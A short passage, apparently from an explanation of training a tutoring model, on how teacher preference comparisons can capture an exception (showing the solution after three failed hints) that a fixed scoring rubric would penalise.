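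The last two rows give different results when the pupil has failed after three hints and should now see the solution. The right reply would lose marks under a rubric that always includes the line about leaving a step. A teacher comparing the two replies will choose the solution, so the exception enters the data without anyone having to anticipate it. The network can learn the exception from such choices if there are enough of them and its features encode that the hints have failed. One more sentence in the rubric would also cover the exception, but only if someone knows to write it.
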